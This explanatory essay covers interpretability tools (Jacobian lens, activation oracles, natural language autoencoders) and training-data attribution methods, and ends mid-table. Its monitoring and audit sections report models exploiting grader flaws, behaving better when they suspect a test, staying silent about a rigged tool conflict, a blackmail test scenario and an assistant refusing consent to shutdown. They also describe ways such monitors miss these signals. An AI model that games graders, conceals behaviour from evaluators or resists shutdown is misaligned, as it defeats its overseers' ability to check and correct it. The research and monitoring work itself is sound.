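Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It reads a vector by the words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final vector changes when a number at an earlier layer rises slightly. The method averages these tables:

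J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

reading = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In these formulas, h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, W_U is the model's last set of weights, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and a thousand ordinary prompts. If J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

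Suppose the running vector has only two numbers. The last weights use the first number as the score for "chickens" and the second as the score for "risk". While the network processes the loan file, the vector at layer 20 is (2, 0), so the logit lens gives "chickens". But the later layers of this network usually convert the first number into the second. The engineer learns this by raising the first number by 1 in three unrelated prompts and measuring the change in the final vector.

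| | Change in "chickens" | Change in "risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The vector at layer 20 has a 2 in the first place, so the Jacobian lens gives "chickens" 0.2 and "risk" 1.6. (This leaves out the rescaling.)

The engineer averages over many prompts because a single prompt would mix up a vector's general effect on which words the model tends to write with how the model uses the vector in that particular text. The engineer also includes later positions so that a word can rank high even when the model is not about to write it.

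Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the lens's reading, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then replaced the vector's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal component along the "Rugby" direction, changing nothing else, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

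They also took vectors for whole concepts and split each into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6 or 7% of a typical concept vector's variance. Yet swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. The lens therefore picks out the part that matters most when the model names a concept. It misses nearly everything else, since the readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' overall variance.

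The basic lens can also identify only ideas that fit in one token. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next word. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a change to how the software calculates gradients that makes readings clearer in the early layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built that change into a version called the J++ lens. The original gives every position equal weight in the average, including some whose gradients are mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor readings. A filter then removes meaningless words from the list. The new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning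 more reliably than the older versions, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the results like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The replication used 30 text sequences and then 150, compared with a thousand in the original, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. The method may need more data or a larger model, but the failed replication is a reason to check a lens on familiar cases before trusting it on a new model. There are now so many lens variants that mischief (2026) drew a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*. Its loose definition of a lens requires output that is "maybe causally relevant".

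### Asking questions about a vector

A lens produces a list of words, and the reader has to guess how they fit together. "Risk", "payments" and "job" could mean that the job makes up for the risk, or that it doesn't. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in sentences. Researchers insert the activation vector into the oracle's prompt where an ordinary token's vector would go, and add a question such as "What language is this text in?"

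To train an oracle, researchers need vectors for which they already know the answers. One set of training examples comes from conversations in which an early instruction determines what the assistant will do later, such as constructing a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle is given a vector from the conversation and learns to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. Oracles do better if they are first trained on a simpler task, such as reproducing the words just before the vector's position.

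Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but researchers can't write the right answer for something they haven't yet found inside a model. They have to hope that training on easy cases carries over to hard ones.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one produced a false explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers used a simple training recipe, so a better-trained oracle might reduce both problems.

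Part of the trouble is that a question can suggest its own answer. If the bank asks whether the missed payments counted against the applicant, the oracle can answer yes without using any information from the vector.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need questions or known answers. The translation programs on Neuronpedia use this method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published it in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

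An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If it comes close, the description must have carried much of the information in the vector. Training minimises the error

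loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector and ĥ is the reconstructed one. To make the result easier to judge, the researchers convert it to the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean‖²

A reconstructor that always gave the average vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the vectors' average squared distance from their mean is 0.50 and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

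Plain copies of the model are no use at first. The verbalizer has never met a vector from a middle layer in place of a token, and it writes nonsense. The training therefore has two stages:

1. The researchers cut passages of text off at random points and save the vector at the last token. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be using at that point to predict the next token. The verbalizer then learns to write Claude's summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the summary. This "warm start" brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.
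2. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions of further vectors. Reinforcement learning rewards it for descriptions that lead to a small error, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. By the end, the variance explained is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Claude sees the text but not the vector, so its summaries are guesses. The warm start therefore teaches the verbalizer what a plausible description looks like, and the second stage rewards only reconstruction. Training never checks whether a description is true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as their scores rose.

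Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a milder form of the same problem, in which normal-looking text carries a private code in its wording. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the text's meaning rather than its exact words.

### Editing "rabbit" into "mouse"

If a description captures something the model uses, researchers should be able to change the model's behaviour predictably by changing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the rhyme about the carrot in Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA's description of the break between the two lines mentioned a rabbit, as expected from the attribution graph for the older Claude model.

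The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one vector from the other, which left a direction standing for the edit. Then they added it to the model's activations at the line break:

new vector = old vector + strength × length of old vector × (edit direction / its length)

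The model had originally ended its second line with "a starving rabbit", but after the edit it wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the failures were strange, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole vector with the reconstructed one instead of adding a direction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the plan, so the choice of layer may explain part of the failure.

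One weakness of the rhyme test is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of a token in the system prompt and added the resulting direction at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers, so the vector must have affected something that the model used to choose between odd and even. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the original result apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

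### What NLAs added to an audit

The researchers also gave NLAs to an AI agent in an auditing game. The target model, like the one in Samuel Marks's 2025 game, exploited flaws in its grader. It had learned about these flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. To win, the agent had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited the grader.

With an NLA and ordinary conversation, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data. The researchers had not reliably achieved this with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the target had added chocolate, and read NLA descriptions of the response, some of which referred to known biases of the grader. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

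This advantage was limited. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. When the agent could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the NLA did not help. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits but not the flawed grader.

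The winning clue may have come from the verbalizer itself. The NLA's training text did not contain the Oxford documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the target and so had the same knowledge in its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as the NLA drawing out what the target knew. That is good enough for auditing the whole model, but less satisfactory for explaining one answer, because a description could mention the study even if the vector did not contain it at that moment.

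### How often the descriptions are true

Many NLA descriptions include claims about the text the model was reading. These are easy to check, whereas nobody can directly check a claim about what the model is "considering". For Opus 4.6, the results of checking claims about the text depended strongly on how specific the claims were.

| Claim about | Example | True |
|---|---|---|
| A theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
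| An entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| A detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the claims and made some mistakes, so these rates are approximate. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage's subject. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned.

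When the researchers read the descriptions, they look for themes and put little weight on details. They check each claim against the input text, which they always have. They trust a claim more if it appears at several nearby tokens, because true claims recurred more often than false ones. They treat an interesting claim as a hypothesis to test by another method, such as an attribution graph or a change to the prompt.

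Deleting a claim and rerunning the reconstructor gives a further hint about whether the claim is true. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

If an NLA described the bank's model as "weighing a loan file with a poor payment record", the bank might reasonably trust the description's general subject. It should not trust a claim of three missed payments when the file lists two. The rules above come entirely from claims that people could check, and it is unknown whether the same rates hold for claims about the model's own processing.

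### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

In August 2026, other researchers used Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to test how much an NLA depends on Claude's initial guesses. They asked Claude for sensible summaries for one NLA, as usual, and for only false statements related to the text for another. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to both and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in the descriptions fitted the text.

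| | Sensible summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods almost caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made the normal NLA less truthful too, even as its reconstruction improved.

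This is possible because the reconstructor needs descriptions that distinguish one vector from another, and false descriptions can do that. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a recipe with chocolate" for every vector about missed payments and "a recipe with vanilla" for every vector about a stable job. The reconstructor would learn the code and recover both kinds of vector, even though both descriptions are false. Paraphrasing would not expose this code, because "a chocolate dessert" would work just as well. Anthropic's check for hidden codes can therefore show that the information lies in the meaning of the words, but not that the meaning is true.

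The false descriptions were also partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached 0.67, so that part alone may account for most of the score.

Training removes some kinds of nonsense. In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's summaries. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, then dropped it within the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was the same for every vector, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Falsehoods that vary with the text can survive training because they are useful to the reconstructor.

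The percentages from Qwen2.5-7B probably don't carry over to a large model. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the researchers trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for the same model. Its normal NLA was already much less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's own runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning rather than rising. Nobody has yet reported starting an NLA for a large model from false summaries, so a more capable verbalizer might still recover from that start.

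However, the objection to treating reconstruction as proof of truth applies at any size. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims than the small one but explained less of the variance (0.61 against 0.70), so ranking them by reconstruction would favor the less truthful one. The better evidence for Anthropic's NLAs comes from the edits that changed the model's output and from the audit, neither of which depends on the reconstruction score.

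### What a state contains and what caused the output

Even a perfectly accurate description of an internal state would not show whether the model used that state to produce its output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "orange" as the top word across several layers. That reading was right, given the instruction, but it does not explain why the model wrote "edly" next, which it did because it was copying the sentence.

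The lens can also miss a concept that the model uses. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at several positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical category both times, but the lens showed it only once. A word's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the idea.

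An NLA's verbalizer may add information that isn't in the vector, because it is a full language model that can draw inferences, whereas a lens is a fixed calculation. Given a vector containing "missed payments" and "loan", the verbalizer might add "high risk of default" because that is what usually follows in texts about loans. The explanation would then be plausible without accurately describing the first model's internal state, which is also the problem with a chatbot's justifications of its own answers.

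To learn what caused the decision, and not only what the activations contain, the bank would need to intervene. It could change "missed two payments" to "made all payments" in an NLA's description, add the resulting direction to the activations, and see whether the gap between "rejected" and "approved" changed. This is easier than activation patching because it doesn't require a second prompt that lines up token by token. A change in the gap would show that the direction can influence the decision. It would be weaker evidence that the original payment information did so by the same route, especially if the engineer had to add an unnaturally strong vector to get any effect.

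Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined a description with a causal test in an audit of Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool returned its result. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the original problem onwards and outweighed those for the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

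The description gave them an idea of where to look, and the graph provided the causal evidence. An NLA on its own reads one vector at one layer, so it cannot show which earlier words produced that vector or how the later layers process it.

### Use in monitoring

Developers want these tools partly because models now do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on monitors that inspect activations directly. After years of trying to explain networks completely, the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months.

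NLAs can be used to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, since it may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 NLA descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never written that it suspected a test. In real coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the NLA was detecting suspicion.

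The Jacobian lens gave similar signs. In some safety tests, its readings included "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for those words from the activations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had previously concealed. This is stronger evidence than the readings alone because it shows that recognising a test had been affecting the model's behaviour.

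This kind of monitor can miss things a reader would catch. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than a check of the written text did. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model expressed its suspicion, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as a secret trigger trained into a model.

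The compute an NLA needs is a further obstacle. It writes about 500 tokens to describe one vector, so describing a vector for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. A lens needs far less compute, only a few multiplications per vector. An operator could use a faster tool, such as a lens, to select suspicious passages and then run an NLA on those.

A false alarm from a monitor matters less than a false explanation. If a monitor wrongly flags a transcript, somebody spends a few minutes reading it, but if the bank passed on a false description, the applicant would get a wrong reason for the refusal. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for turning activations into text, though Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says more generally that many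 monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

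## Can an answer be traced back to the training data?

Training data attribution is the search for the training examples that an output depended on. In small experiments, one recent method predicts almost perfectly how a model would have behaved if it had been trained on slightly different data. It needs the training data, saved states from the training run and several times as much computing power as the training. Methods that need less computing power are far less accurate. People who have only a model's weights can't apply any of these methods to its original training.

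The exact question is how an output would have changed if certain examples had been absent. Suppose the developer of the bank's model suspects that 200 forum posts about unreliable borrowers helped to produce "rejected". The developer could delete the posts, train the model again from the start and rerun the loan prompt. If the probability of "rejected" fell from 0.33 to 0.25, the posts would have contributed 0.08. (These numbers are invented.)

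Retraining the model without a particular document would test whether that document influenced the answer, but each training run is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics chips, at a rental price of about $2.75 million. The developer also wouldn't know which documents to suspect, and checking them one at a time would take a new training run for each of several billion documents.

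### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for much simpler models, estimate the result of retraining from the finished model alone. The derivation starts from the assumption that training has found the weights θ with the lowest average penalty J(θ) over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra importance, ε. The best weights shift slightly, to the lowest point of

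J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the penalty on that example. At a lowest point the slope is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

The slope must stay at zero as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε, starting from ε = 0, therefore gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes when each weight moves. Every example has a share of 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. The change in an output f is then approximately

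(1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient of the loss on the example, ∇L, gives the direction in which the example pulled the weights. The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is small where the other examples strongly constrain them. The gradient of the output, ∇f, converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer.

For example, a model with a single weight w might be trained on ten files like the applicant's, of which four ended in "rejected" and six in "approved". Its probability of "rejected" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and training settles at p = 0.4, where w is about −0.41.

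| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output | p(1 − p) | 0.24 |
| Curvature | p(1 − p) | 0.24 |
| Gradient of one "rejected" file | p − 1 | −0.6 |

Removing one "rejected" file should change the output by 0.1 × 0.24 × (1/0.24) × (−0.6) = −0.06, to 0.34. Retraining on the remaining nine files gives 3/9, or 0.333, so the estimate is close. Adding up the separate estimates for all four "rejected" files lowers the probability by 0.24, to 0.16, but a model retrained without them would give 0. The formula is a linear approximation around the current weights, so it becomes less accurate the further the weights move.

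A large model adds two difficulties. First, with 32 billion weights, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. One popular approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller tables. Second, developers stop training a language model before it reaches a lowest point, and there may be many such points anyway. The scores therefore estimate something somewhat different, which is roughly how the finished model would change if someone trained it slightly more on the example while keeping its weights and outputs close to their present values.

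### Influence in a model with 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the first large-scale use of influence functions in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, while earlier work had stopped at about 300 million.

In one case, an AI assistant told a user that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages merely shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, talks to a crew about to leave it behind. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages shared few words with the answer but had the same theme of wanting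 to go on living.

The larger models showed the same move towards abstract connections in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. Surprisingly, though, a passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt. "George Washington was the first president" would therefore do little to help a model complete "The first president was".

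Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data, though for most questions they scanned at least 10 million passages. They also left out the attention layers and studied models before fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The Hal passage may help explain how the model became able to give such an answer, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

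Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) later extended the search in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They scored all 365 million training examples of a model with 8 billion parameters, using TrackStar, a method that compresses the gradients.

### Tests against actual retraining

To check an attribution method, researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and record how its output changes. They repeat this with other random parts, then calculate how closely the method's predictions correlate with the recorded changes. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 400 retrainings of GPT-2, each starting from the published model, and varied only the fine-tuning data.

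| Method | What it works from | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced the best of these methods. It treats the whole training run as one calculation and works backwards through it, adding up how each example affected the final output at every update. This gives the exact slope that the other methods approximate. In a test with Gemma 2B, another small language model, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when 1% of the fine-tuning data was left out, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC is still a straight-line estimate, so its accuracy falls when 20% of the data is left out.

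MAGIC has to work through the training run again for each output, which takes three to five times as much computing as the training itself. At that rate, explaining a single token from Olmo 3 32B would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which the effects of small changes to the data vary smoothly, and many standard procedures need adjusting to meet that requirement.

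Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC to a larger model, which had 7 billion parameters and extra training on biology texts. When they removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most important for answering biosecurity questions and retrained the model, its average penalty on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

### The same data can produce different models

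Training begins with random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. One might give "rejected" a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.40. If the developer removed the forum posts, retrained once and got 0.25, the random seed (the number that sets these random choices) might account for the whole difference.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much this matters. They compared the variance between runs on the same data with the variance caused by changing the data. The ratio was 0.39 for a small language model and 3.43 for an image classifier. Random variation of this kind lowers the correlation that a test can show:

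measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ratio / number of runs per dataset).

For the image classifier, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per dataset and 0.77 with five. Some poor published results may therefore be due as much to the test as to the method. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the random variation and correct for it, which reduces the number of retrainings needed by a factor of two to five.

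Ilyas and Engstrom avoided the problem by fixing the initial weights and the order of the examples. They asked how one specific model would have differed if its training data had changed, much as Gumbel sampling can show how one specific answer would have differed with the same noise. This is the right question about the model that rejected the applicant. But the older methods aim to predict the average over many possible training runs, so they did poorly partly because they were tested on a different question.

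Even an average over training runs may miss some of the data's influence. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, suggest looking at the whole range of models that a dataset could produce. In a small example, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The forum posts could similarly make the probability of "rejected" vary less between training runs without raising its average.

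### What the highest-ranked documents contain

People usually expect an influential document to state the fact or rule that the model used. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence* (2026) by training small models with and without the relevant sentences. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two.

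They then looked at facts that the model learned only when those sentences were present. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because of how the method adjusts scores for short texts.

A sentence that mentions only Paris may still have influenced the answer by making "Paris" more likely in general. The retraining results support this. The full model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts covered by its training data, and the model retrained without the supporting sentences got only 261 of those wrong. Related text may have been enough for some of the others, though the filter probably missed some supporting sentences and the test was multiple-choice. These models are also tiny by current standards. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training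 Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrowed as models got larger.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a more definite fault, which is that some attribution methods did worse when more documents taught the same fact. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the right ones appeared in its top 50. The score of another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared rare words, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

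The one-weight model helps explain the failure. Its gradient for a "rejected" file is p − 1, which is −0.6 when p is 0.4 but only −0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a model has learned something thoroughly, the documents that taught it produce gradients close to zero. Yu and colleagues replaced the penalty with one whose gradient doesn't shrink in this way and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate set of real facts, the new penalty alone also improved the methods' predictions of what retraining would do.

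### Finding the same words

Searching for matching text is far easier than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an answer with the full training data of the OLMo models, which is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model.

The tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary. For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the data. It keeps the runs with the least common tokens and shows up to ten documents that contain each one. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

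In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMoTrace found the same line of working, ending in 210, in the data from the later stages of training. The match is a good reason to suspect that the model had memorised the line, but it isn't proof, because a model that could do the calculation would write much the same thing.

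Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes. If the bank's model writes "a higher risk of default", the tool might display ten of the many thousands of documents containing that phrase. Deleting those ten from the training data would probably not change the answer. A text that did affect the answer may also share no wording with it, as the story about Hal shows. The search can fail even on copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short matches that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

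### Open weights without open data

All these methods need the training documents, either to calculate their gradients or to search their text. The bank's open-weight model came without them, so owning the hardware doesn't help. The bank could search a public collection of web pages instead, but it wouldn't know which pages the developer had used. MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints saved during training, and Quirke and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama and Qwen release only the final one.

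The bank can still study any training it does itself. If it fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of its own past decisions, it has the documents and can save the checkpoints. It could run MAGIC, or retrain without the decisions of one strict loan officer to see whether "rejected" becomes less likely. Either method would show only the effect of the bank's own files, not the effect of the model's earlier training.

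Fully open models are the exception. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo models, and a few other groups do the same for theirs. The strongest version of Olmo 3, released in late 2025, scored close to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of similar size, on reasoning tests. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than either.

Open data has already helped researchers study why reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can improve open-weight models at mathematics as much as correct rewards do. One possible reason is that the models had already seen the test problems, but nobody could check this without the training data. Ettinger and colleagues released a set of training problems for Olmo 3 after removing overlaps with its earlier data, so that researchers can study the effect of the rewards separately from the effect of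 having seen the problems before.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies influence functions to fully open OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but covers only their fine-tuning data.

### From influential documents to a reason

Even in an accurate ranking, the top documents may each have little influence on the answer. In the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, few passages scored above 0.1. A score of 0.1 means that a second copy of the passage would make the whole answer about 10% more probable. For a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. The top 1% of 10 million passages is 100,000 passages, so a developer who read the first 20 might find an interesting theme but would have seen very little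 of what produced the answer.

Later training further complicates the search. A document that helped a model learn something early on may be unnecessary by the end of training if the model has since learned the same thing from other documents. Fine-tuning can then change which of its abilities the model uses. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the influence calculation to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

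In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so there may be no human-written document to trace an answer back to. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes an effort to identify which attempts taught a model a particular behaviour. One measure scored 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers generated new attempts from the same saved model, it scored 0.53, which they couldn't distinguish from chance.

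A ranking also doesn't show which property of a document mattered. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues looked for the source of toxic language in a small model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

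Some documents ranked high because they shared common words such as "the" with the toxic text, and others because of a single odd token in a harmless passage. The researchers separated these cases from clusters of toxic words, a property of the text that they could state and test. When they then discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

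Developers sometimes find a simpler cause, such as the faulty training data that made one model repeatedly switch languages. The loan answer is more likely to resemble the toxicity case. If the highest-ranked documents were forum posts about unreliable borrowers, the model might have learned from their claims about missed payments, their harsh tone or how often they used the word "rejected". To tell these apart, the developer would have to rewrite the posts, changing one property at a time, and retrain the model.

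## Is there one correct and complete explanation of an output?

An output usually does not have one correct and complete explanation, judged by the tests researchers now use. Several explanations of the same output can reproduce the model's behaviour and still describe different computations. Some of these differences are harmless. Leave-one-out and Shapley values ranked the two facts in the loan file differently because they answer different questions, and both answers can be right. It is more troubling when two explanations answer the same question and pass the same tests but contradict each other.

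### Two explanations of four neurons

Suppose the bank uses a tiny network to decide which files a person should review. The network looks for two warning signs, missed payments (p) and an unstable job (u), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It should ask for a review only when exactly one sign is present, because the other cases are clear. Logicians call this function XOR, short for "exclusive or". The network has four neurons:

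- Neuron 1 = ReLU(p − u)
- Neuron 2 = ReLU(u − p)
- Neuron 3 = ReLU(p + u)
- Neuron 4 = ReLU(p + u − 1)

output = neuron 1 + neuron 2 + neuron 3 − 2 × neuron 4

An output above 0.5 means "review".

| Warning signs | Neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 | Output of 1 and 2 alone | Output of 3 and 4 alone | Output of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
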